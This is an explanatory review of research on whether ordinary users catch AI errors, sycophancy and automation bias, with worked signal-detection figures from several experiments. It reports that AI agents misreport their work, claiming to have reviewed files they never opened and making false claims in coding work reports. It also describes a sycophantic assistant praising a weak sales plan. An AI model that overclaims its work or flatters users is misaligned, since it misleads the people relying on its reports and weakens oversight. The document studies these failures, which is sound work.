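# Whether ordinary users can spot misaligned or sycophantic AI behaviour at work

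## What would a user have to notice, and how is noticing measured?

Human oversight of AI means a person checks what an AI system produces and steps in when something is wrong. Laws and codes of ethics in many countries now require it for high-risk uses, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024). In ordinary workplaces, the checking mostly falls to lay users, people who work with an AI system without training in how engineers build and evaluate it. A doctor or an accountant may know the task well and still be a lay user of the AI. How well lay users oversee AI depends partly on the faults they face, because some faults leave far more visible evidence than others.

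### One forecast, three faults

Suppose a sales manager asks an AI assistant to review next year's forecast before it goes to the finance director. The assistant adds up the four quarterly figures, 412,000, 389,000, 455,000 and 430,000, and writes 1,786,000. The true total is 1,686,000. The manager can find this error by adding the figures on the page again, without any other information.

Suppose instead that the sums are right but the plan is weak. Sales have grown by about 5% a year, the plan is based on 40% growth, and no new product or customer explains the jump. The manager mentions spending the whole weekend on it, and the assistant calls the plan ambitious and well grounded. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when the facts or the quality of the work do not warrant it. The review contains no clear-cut error, such as a wrong sum. To notice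 the sycophancy, the manager needs either an independent view of the plan, which the review was supposed to provide, or some idea of what the assistant would have said if a stranger had written the plan.

In another version, the assistant writes that it compared the forecast with the sales records of all twelve branches, but it opened the records of only nine. Reporting a check that never took place is a clear case of misaligned behaviour, which is conduct by a model that departs from what its users or developers intend, as distinct from an honest mistake. Sycophancy is another case, since a manager who asks for a review wants an accurate one. The manager can't tell from the wording that the claim about the sales records is false, and the forecast may even be sound. The evidence is in the log of files the assistant opened, which the manager may never see.

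Current AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, do this often. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. Even under lenient scoring, which counted a file as touched if the record included one line unique to it, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file, so a false claim about procedure can hide real failures in the work.

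Smyth and colleagues check only whether the agent's own transcript contradicts its report. They don't guess at intent, which nobody can observe in a model. Their test is a workable way to distinguish misreporting from ordinary error, because the contradicting record was already available to the model when it wrote the report.

Agents also misreport their work outside test suites. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one conversation, the agent said its change would make sure certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded every instruction it read. The agent had made the edit, but the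 user had to test it to find out that the claim about it was wrong. Developers are better placed to run such a test than a sales manager is. Even so, users in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated tasks, describe finding out only later that an agent had not done what it reported. Such misreported actions made up 10.3% of the accounts. These accounts cannot show how many false reports went undiscovered.

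### The dispute over sycophancy

Researchers agree that AI sycophancy matters but disagree about which behaviours count as sycophantic. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. The experts also rated 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while subtler ways of showing deference or sparing feelings, through tone or omitted criticism, averaged 0.14, close to neutral. The average ranking was stable across the group, but individual experts' ratings of any given behaviour varied considerably.

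In the office example, many experts would hesitate to apply the word to an assistant that said nothing about the 40% growth figure. Silence is also the hardest form of the behaviour for the manager to catch, because the assistant has made no statement about the figure that the manager could object to.

Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with open agreement with a user's checkable mistake, and only one with implicit deference to the user's competence or status. Results therefore generalise poorly from one study to another. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that rank Google's Gemini at opposite ends. SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, found it the most sycophantic of the models tested. ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and the acceptance of the user's framing in open-ended advice, found it the least. These results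 can both be right, because a model that refuses to change a correct total when a user disputes it may still overpraise a bad plan. Finding that users can spot one of these habits is therefore little evidence that they can spot the other.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a response is sycophantic only if the user has given some cue, the model shifts towards that cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Warmth alone does not count. In the manager's case, the remark about the weekend is the cue, and the lost scrutiny is the failure to examine the growth rate. If the plan had been good, the same kind words would have been harmless. The rule is clearer than most, though it might miss unearned praise for a plan that the manager pasted in without comment, which the broader definition covers.

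In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy, from asking a model "Are you sure?" to having a second model grade the answers. They found that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. A high score on such a test is evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether people would notice the sycophancy at work.

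### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It has two classic forms. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the manager overlooks a double-counted order that the assistant never mentioned. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice without verifying it, or despite contrary information, as when the manager copies the wrong total into the summary.

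Both terms come from aviation research in the 1990s, including *Automation Bias*, in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots in simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a related experiment with 80 undergraduates. Students with an automated monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always accurate.

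The aid still helped overall. Aided students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and unaided students to about 84. The aided students estimated the machine's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, so people can follow a system even when they underestimate its reliability.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and argue that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on AI at the right moments. This is one reason to measure behaviour rather than attitudes. Studies need to count both overreliance (accepting AI output that is wrong) and underreliance (rejecting output that is right). Twenty of the 22 experiments used people who were new to the task, so they provide limited evidence about skilled staff.

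### Catching faults and crying wolf

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that a person flags or overrides. A manager who rejected every review would score 100% but be useless as a checker, so the catch rate should be reported with the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs that the person flags or overrides. Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues proposed as a framework for human oversight of AI, combines the two rates.

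The theory assumes that each output leaves the checker with some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for faulty outputs than for sound ones, with a good deal of overlap. The checker acts when the impression passes a certain level, called the decision criterion. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

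The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. At a d′ of 2, someone with no bias toward or against flagging catches 84% of faults and wrongly flags 16% of sound outputs. The criterion is c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)], and a positive value means the person is reluctant to flag.

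For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 adults in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none dealt in them professionally. Each saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from a multi-modal AI model, which combined pictures with written data. Three automotive experts had settled the right answers beforehand, and the AI's verdicts were right on 75% of trials.

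Participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. The advice was correct on 75% of trials and wrong on 25%, so the false alarm rate is 20.8 ÷ 75, or about 28%, and the catch rate is 9.7 ÷ 25, or about 39%. The z-values are roughly −0.59 and −0.28, which gives a poor d′ of about 0.3. Participants reached the right answer on about 64% of trials, and they would have reached it on 75% by always agreeing with the AI.

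The table shows whether more suspicion would have helped. It covers 100 outputs, 25 of them faulty, and changes only how readily users flag outputs, with d′ fixed at 0.3.

| Sound outputs wrongly flagged | Faulty outputs caught | Faults caught, of 25 | False alarms, of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 4 | 8 |
| 28% (the experiment) | 39% | 10 | 21 |
| 50% | 62% | 16 | 38 |
| 80% | 87% | 22 | 60 |

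The catch rate rises from 16% to 87% without the checker becoming any better at telling good advice from bad. Any study that reports only how many errors people caught, for example after a warning, therefore cannot rule out that their ability to tell the two apart stayed the same.

The car experiment shows the same shift in the opposite direction. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. With the fuller display, overrides of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, and overrides of correct advice fell from 32.2% to 22.6%. By the formula, d′ changed little, from about 0.31 to 0.38, and Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the extra information helped people separate right advice from wrong. Accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because the advice was usually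 right and people followed it more often. A firm that tracked only accuracy would therefore have recorded an improvement even though its staff caught fewer of the model's errors.

The experiment did not record what participants thought before they saw the advice, so an override might mean that someone had spotted a flaw in the AI's verdict, or merely that they had their own opinion of the car.

The pattern also appears outside used cars. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of words, with or without AI help. Direct recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people wanted before saying yes (their criterion), but people's ability to tell whether the theme was present (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different.

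Some of the evidence comes from professionals at their own work. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including ones on dermatologists assessing skin lesions and doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopies. When the AI contradicted their own judgement, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. The formula gives a d′ of a little over 0.4 for these pooled figures. (The paper counts following correct advice as the hit, whereas a catch rate counts rejecting wrong advice, but d′ is the same either way.) The average covers very different tasks, so it is weak evidence about any one profession, but it doesn't seem to suggest that expertise in a task makes people good judges of AI advice.

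How suspicious ought a user to be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of people's skill in using AI, gives the standard answer. A checker should flag an output when the evidence is at least β\* times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one, where

β\* = (share sound ÷ share faulty) × (value of passing sound work + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

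The first ratio is 3 when advice is right 75% of the time and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. In the second case, a sensible user will accept almost everything unless misses are very harmful. A low catch rate may therefore be a reasonable response to a system that seldom fails, and doesn't prove that users are careless. It is still a problem if the rare failures are serious.

Measuring how well one person notices errors is also difficult. Researchers usually use seeded errors, which are mistakes placed in AI output on purpose, and each test contains only a few. Someone who catches three out of three has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number caught and one to the number of errors, which turns three out of three into 87.5%. Scores based on so few errors are still imprecise, so comparisons between groups are more reliable than judgments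 about individuals.

### Noticing, resisting and reporting

Overrides show what people did, which can differ from what they noticed. People notice a fault when they recognise that the output is wrong, flattering or unfaithful to the request. They resist it when they keep it from shaping their decisions or beliefs. They report it when they tell someone who can act on it, such as a colleague, the IT department or the company that made the system.

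Skitka's flight experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. For omission errors, any response to an event counted as awareness, even if the student pressed the wrong button, so the score measured little besides noticing. Commission errors were harder to interpret because a student who obeyed a wrong instruction might never have looked at the gauges, or might have looked and believed the machine instead. Skitka later ran scenario studies that put both kinds of information equally in view to separate these explanations. The difference affects the remedy, since a reminder to look at the gauges doesn't help someone who has already read and dismissed them.

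People can also resist without noticing anything. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, but they also kept their own wrong answer in about two thirds of the cases where the AI was right. Much of that resistance was reluctance to change their minds rather than vigilance. Noticing also doesn't guarantee resistance. The manager may recognise the praise as flattery and still walk into the finance director's office more confident than before, and experiments have found that warnings can change how people perceive a flattering model without changing its influence on them.

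Reporting an error is a further step that takes its own time and effort. When the developers studied by Yang and colleagues challenged a false claim, dealing with it took on average 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's recorded working time. The developers made those challenges to the agent itself. A manager who corrects a wrong total and carries on has noticed and resisted the error but hasn't reported it, so nobody else learns that it happened.

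Reporting is also useful when a doubt is too weak to justify an override. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts stopping work as a false alarm if no written rule has been broken, and recommends raising the matter with whoever is responsible for the decision. For example, a manager who half suspects that the assistant skipped three branches has good reason to ask someone for the log, even though the suspicion doesn't justify throwing out the review.

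## How often do people at work catch mistakes in AI output?

There is no single catch rate for work in general. In experiments that planted mistakes in AI output, trained people caught from about a fifth to a little over half of them, depending on how large the mistake was and how well the person knew the task. Invented references in medical papers and court filings show that many mistakes also get through outside experiments, but they don't show what share people catch.

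### Doctors with flawed advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations alongside their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

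Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. For the accuracy of the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%.

These averages understate the harm per error because they include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice would have averaged about 62% on the others, since (84.9 + 61.7) ÷ 2 = 73.3. The same calculation for the leading diagnosis also gives about 62%, against 90.5% with sound advice. By this estimate the drop is large, but many physicians still reached a reasonable diagnosis despite a bad recommendation.

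The 62% is not a catch rate. The trial's registration on MedPath awards half marks for a reasonable alternative diagnosis, so the figure is an average score and not a share of cases. A physician who never opened the recommendation could also avoid the error without noticing it. And because every physician had access to some AI advice, the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians.)

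### Teachers and a wrong mark

The trial can't show whether the physicians would have resisted the same bad advice from a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a related experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grading system had.

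The researchers also varied whether the error was harsh or lenient. Four of the student's five answers were correct in the harsh condition, so the work deserved 8, while only one was correct in the lenient condition, where the work deserved 2. The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were right, so they could work out the proper mark by counting.

Teachers were more willing to accept an unfairly low mark if they thought it came from an AI. When the suggested mark was too low, their own marks were an average of 1.38 points from the correct one if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too high, the average gaps were 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, and the difference was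 not statistically significant.

The label made little difference compared with the error that remained under both labels. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. On average, about half of the error remained after teachers checked a harsh mark, and a little over 60% after they checked a lenient one, even though the right answer was more or less on the page. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may reflect the teachers' own standards, such as credit for effort. The averages also don't show whether every teacher moved the mark about halfway, or half of them fixed it and the rest left it unchanged.

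The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and little or no effect on teachers outside each of these groups. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about these comparisons because some of the estimates overlap. Still, the comparisons provide no evidence that being comfortable with technology makes someone a better checker.

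The teachers were also somewhat reluctant to let AI grade, averaging −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5 when asked afterwards. Goulas and colleagues link most of the label's effect in the harsh condition to how able the teachers thought the grader was. That explanation looks weak, because the teachers rated the grader's ability after marking the work, and in both conditions they rated the supposed colleague as more able than the AI.

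### Twelve raters and 26 planted errors

Unlike the previous two experiments, *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured false alarms in a way that allows a d′ to be calculated. The EduPanel system uses AI to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on matters such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos alone. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores.

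The researchers replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points from the original. They kept 26 that a rater could verify from the video. In the instructions, they warned that the assistant could be wrong but didn't mention planted errors.

If agreement of 2 or less on a five-point scale counts as flagging, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound scores. This gives

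d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.1

which is far better than the 0.3 for the people judging used cars with AI advice. The criterion c is about 0.7, so the raters were reluctant to flag. They caught 51% of undeserved praise and 40% of undeserved criticism.

Raters were much more likely to catch larger errors. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. On the 1-to-5 scale, a four-point error means giving the worst possible work the top score, or the reverse, and raters missed nearly half of these.

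The experiment's conditions favoured the raters. They had watched and scored every video before seeing the AI's score. The researchers had removed planted errors that required outside knowledge or on which the raters' own scores showed no clear consensus. They also excluded from the comparison six genuine AI scores that were more than a point off. An employee skimming a report has none of these advantages, so 1.1 is probably towards the upper end of what to expect for this kind of work.

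Dong and colleagues remark that raters often recognised a bad score without revising their own. Keeping their own score was mostly the right response in this design, because raters had already scored the video before they saw the AI's score. When the AI's score was false, raters revised their own 21% of the time, and only 17% of those revisions moved towards the false score, which comes to about 11 of 312 ratings. Many raters who didn't flag an error also didn't move towards it, so raters resisted more errors than they noticed.

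The AI also caught mistakes that the people had missed. One video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 raters accepted the explanation. Their teaching experience didn't make up for missing knowledge of biology, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. EduPanel correctly flagged the error.

### Does knowing the task help?

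The meiosis video suggests that checkers need to know the specific material they are checking, so people who know it might catch more mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, meaning specific and crediting effort over talent. The AI's verdict was right on 80% of the items.

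When participants saw only the AI's verdict, without reasons, tutors followed it in 66% of the cases where it was wrong, and online participants in 76%. But the items were hard, and with no AI, tutors got 52% of them wrong and online participants 54%. The wrong verdict therefore added about 14 percentage points of error for tutors and 22 for online participants.

The tutors were more suspicious of the AI than the online participants were, but no better at telling when it was wrong. They rejected more of its wrong verdicts (34% against 24%) but also more of its sound ones (21% against 13%). As a result, d′, which measures how well people distinguish the two, was about 0.4 for both groups. Because the AI was usually right, the tutors' extra suspicion lowered their accuracy. Averaged over all versions of the task, they were right 71% of the time and the online participants 75%. Always agreeing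 with the AI would have scored 80%.

This was a weak test of expertise, however, because the tutors were 22 years old on average, everyone took a short lesson on effective praise beforehand, and without AI the tutors did no better than the online participants. Participants made each of these judgements in about six or seven seconds. When the AI also gave written reasons, they took longer and accepted more of its mistakes. The tutors accepted 75% of them.

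Calculations from Chen and colleagues' figures show that both groups' answers were a better check on the AI before they had seen its verdicts. In the condition without AI, the tutors' answers would have contradicted 48% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 25% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The online participants' d′ was nearly 0.7.

Mammography is a stronger test because experience makes a real difference to skill there. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard diagnostic categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

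The groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct, with inexperienced readers getting 79.7% right and very experienced readers 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced readers. In the table, which includes these results alongside the others, a wrong suggestion counts as caught only if the reader then chose the right category.

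| Who was checking | Faulty output caught | Sound output rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EduPanel raters | 44% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Mammogram readers, very experienced | 46% | 18% | 0.8 |
| Mammogram readers, moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 0.2 |
| Mammogram readers, inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 0.0 |
| Tutors, AI verdict only | 34% | 21% | 0.4 |
| Online participants, AI verdict only | 24% | 13% | 0.4 |

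Inexperienced mammogram readers corrected wrong suggestions no more often than they changed right ones to wrong ones. Very experienced readers corrected far more of the wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the right ones, which shows that they were better at telling the two apart. The d′ values for mammograms are a little too low, because a reader who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one is counted as having missed the error.

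A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), 20 radiology residents decided how to manage invented breast-imaging cases. Wrong AI estimates of cancer risk worsened the decisions of early-stage residents but not those of advanced residents. The cases were written descriptions and the sample was small, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

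Expertise helps, then, when people can do the particular task well without the AI. A job title or general familiarity with the field helps much less. Even among the very experienced mammogram readers, more than half of the AI's wrong suggestions led to a wrong reading.

People may not feel less sure when the advice is bad. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) tested clinicians with a decision-support system for autism. The clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not track the system's accuracy. A workplace that relies on staff to ask for a second opinion when they feel unsure would miss many of these mistakes.

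### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Professionals can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and compared the readings with the pooled judgement of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

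When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the probabilities they reported moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, and less accurate when its prediction fell in the middle range. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence:

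log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. (The d here is a weight, unrelated to d′.) An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what the reader already knows. In the best-fitting model, b was smaller than d, which means that radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

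In a made-up case, a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply those odds by 4, giving 8 to 1. But if the AI is partly reacting to the same shadow, its prediction may add only a factor of 2, and the right answer is 4 to 1. A radiologist who ignores this overlap but gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5) also arrives at 4 to 1, because the two mistakes happen to cancel. If the AI had picked up something entirely new, the right answer would have been 8 to 1, and the half-weight answer would have been too low.

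Professionals underweight AI here and follow its mistakes elsewhere partly because the experiments look at different cases. The teachers saw only a wrong mark, so the experiment could not show whether they discount good advice. The radiologists saw an AI that made its own mistakes at its own rate, and they had first studied its track record and 50 sample cases. The AI also gave them probabilities, whereas ChatGPT would give a fluent written argument.

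The two findings are compatible. Someone can give AI too little weight overall and still be misled by a particular wrong prediction. Similarly, people in the data pooled by Berger and colleagues accepted some bad advice while keeping many of their own errors. Telling the radiologists to trust the AI less in general would probably have made their results worse in cases where the AI was confident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

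### Mistakes that reached print or court

Experiments leave out the colleagues, editors and deadlines of ordinary work, while finished documents reflect the effects of all three. Invented references are the easiest mistake to trace in these documents, because checking one only requires finding out whether the cited work exists.

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They found 4,046 references to works that do not exist, in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fake reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one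 in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Each of these got past the paper's authors and the journal's reviewers and editors. When Topaz's team did the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

The true number of fake references is probably higher, because the automated check covered only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research. Those made up 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references (HealthDay, 2026), and an invented work seems less likely than a real one to have an identifier. However, some of the fakes have nothing to do with AI. Topaz attributes the steep rise since 2024 largely to AI tools, which fits the timing, but the audit did not establish how each reference came about.

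Bove (2026) recounts in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that Topaz began the audit after a mistake of his own. He had used an AI tool to polish a manuscript, and it added a source that did not exist. He found out only when the journal asked about the reference. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove.

People also miss AI errors in court documents. The legal analyst Damien Charlotin keeps a catalogue of legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated material, such as invented citations, and by late May 2026 it held 1,459. New cases turned up two or three times a month when he started it about a year earlier, and about five times a day by May 2026. The catalogue only includes errors that someone caught. Usually, whoever filed the document missed the error and someone else, such as the judge or the opposing side, noticed it.

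None of these counts gives a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented references people removed before they submitted their work. The same published rate of one in 277 papers (0.36%) would result if AI tools had put a fake reference into 1% of all drafts and authors and journals had caught 64% of the affected papers, or if the tools had put one into 10% of drafts and authors and journals had caught 96%.

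For the same reason, the rise since 2023 doesn't show that people have become more careless. More authors now use AI, so missed errors would increase even if everyone checked as carefully as before. Neither the audit nor the catalogue compares experts with anyone else, so they can't support Bove's claim that experts are no less likely than others to be duped. They do show that professional review misses many errors that a database search would have exposed.

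### Rarer errors in newer models

Most of the AI systems in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. The physicians consulted ChatGPT-4o, the tutors saw verdicts from a version of GPT-4, and the radiologists used an image classifier from 2019. The mammogram experiment used no AI, only suggestions that the researchers had made up. Newer models make fewer mistakes of many kinds. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) cites industry reports that some tools, including ChatGPT, now invent fewer references because they check their output.

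The age of the models matters less than it might seem, because the researchers chose many of the errors themselves. The experiments measured how people respond to a wrong answer in front of them, and there is no obvious reason for that to have changed much. But how often AI gives wrong answers has changed. In the experiments, the advice was wrong in half of the physicians' cases in the flawed-advice group, 30% of the later mammograms and 20% of the tutoring items. Even one error in every five outputs gives people reason to stay alert.

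Suppose only 1% of outputs are faulty and an office's checkers are as good as the EduPanel raters. Out of 1,000 outputs, they would catch about four of the ten faulty ones and raise 99 false alarms. Few offices would tolerate so many false alarms for long. If the checkers flagged outputs less readily, so that they flagged only 1% of sound ones, they would catch about 12% of the faults with the same ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones (d′ of 1.1). For errors as small as the two-point ones in EduPanel, they would catch closer to 6%.

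These are projections from one small experiment, not measurements. They assume that people's ability to tell good output from bad stays the same as errors become rare, but it could well decline with lack of practice. It is less certain whether the remaining errors are also harder to spot. A model that has stopped making simple mistakes will tend to fail on the difficult parts of a job, which the user is least able to check. But errors in difficult work are not always difficult to check. An invented reference in an otherwise excellent report is as easy to look up as before, if the user still thinks it worth checking.

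## Why do capable people accept wrong output?

Missing knowledge explains some of the errors people let through, such as the misplaced step in the meiosis video. It doesn't explain why the Greek teachers, who had a checklist of the right answers, still left about half of a wrong mark in place. People who could find an error may stop thinking once an answer is on the screen, decide that a check isn't worth the time, feel that the work is someone else's responsibility, or drop a doubt after reading the model's arguments. The evidence for these explanations varies in quality.

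### Less thinking once an answer is available

Puzzles that need only school arithmetic are a good test of the first explanation, because a lack of expertise can't explain a wrong answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick mistake. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

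Participants with AI had a chat window running GPT-4o next to each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when it gave correct answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. Participants with AI opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the AI's answer was wrong, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time.

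The 79.8% excludes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. It also includes mistakes they would have made anyway, since people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. If all of it came from the 53% of puzzles on which people consulted the faulty AI, then about 27% of those consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528) led someone to get a puzzle wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

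Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result. However, the experiments recorded participants' answers but not their reasoning. Shaw and Nave counted every adopted wrong answer as surrender, even if the participant had carefully considered the explanation and found it convincing. The evidence that AI answers change people's conclusions is therefore stronger than the evidence that people stop thinking.

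Their broader theory treats AI as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) argues that this theory faces significant challenges as it stands and defends a rival account. The experimental results don't depend on which theory is right.

AI also made people surer of themselves. Average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence the AI expressed. Their confidence stayed high after the AI was gone.

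Doubt often prompts people to check an answer, so misplaced confidence makes them less likely to catch a mistake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could decline to answer. When they had AI advice that was usually wrong, and no money was at stake, they almost stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers they would have given without it. Paying people for accuracy reduced these effects but didn't remove them.

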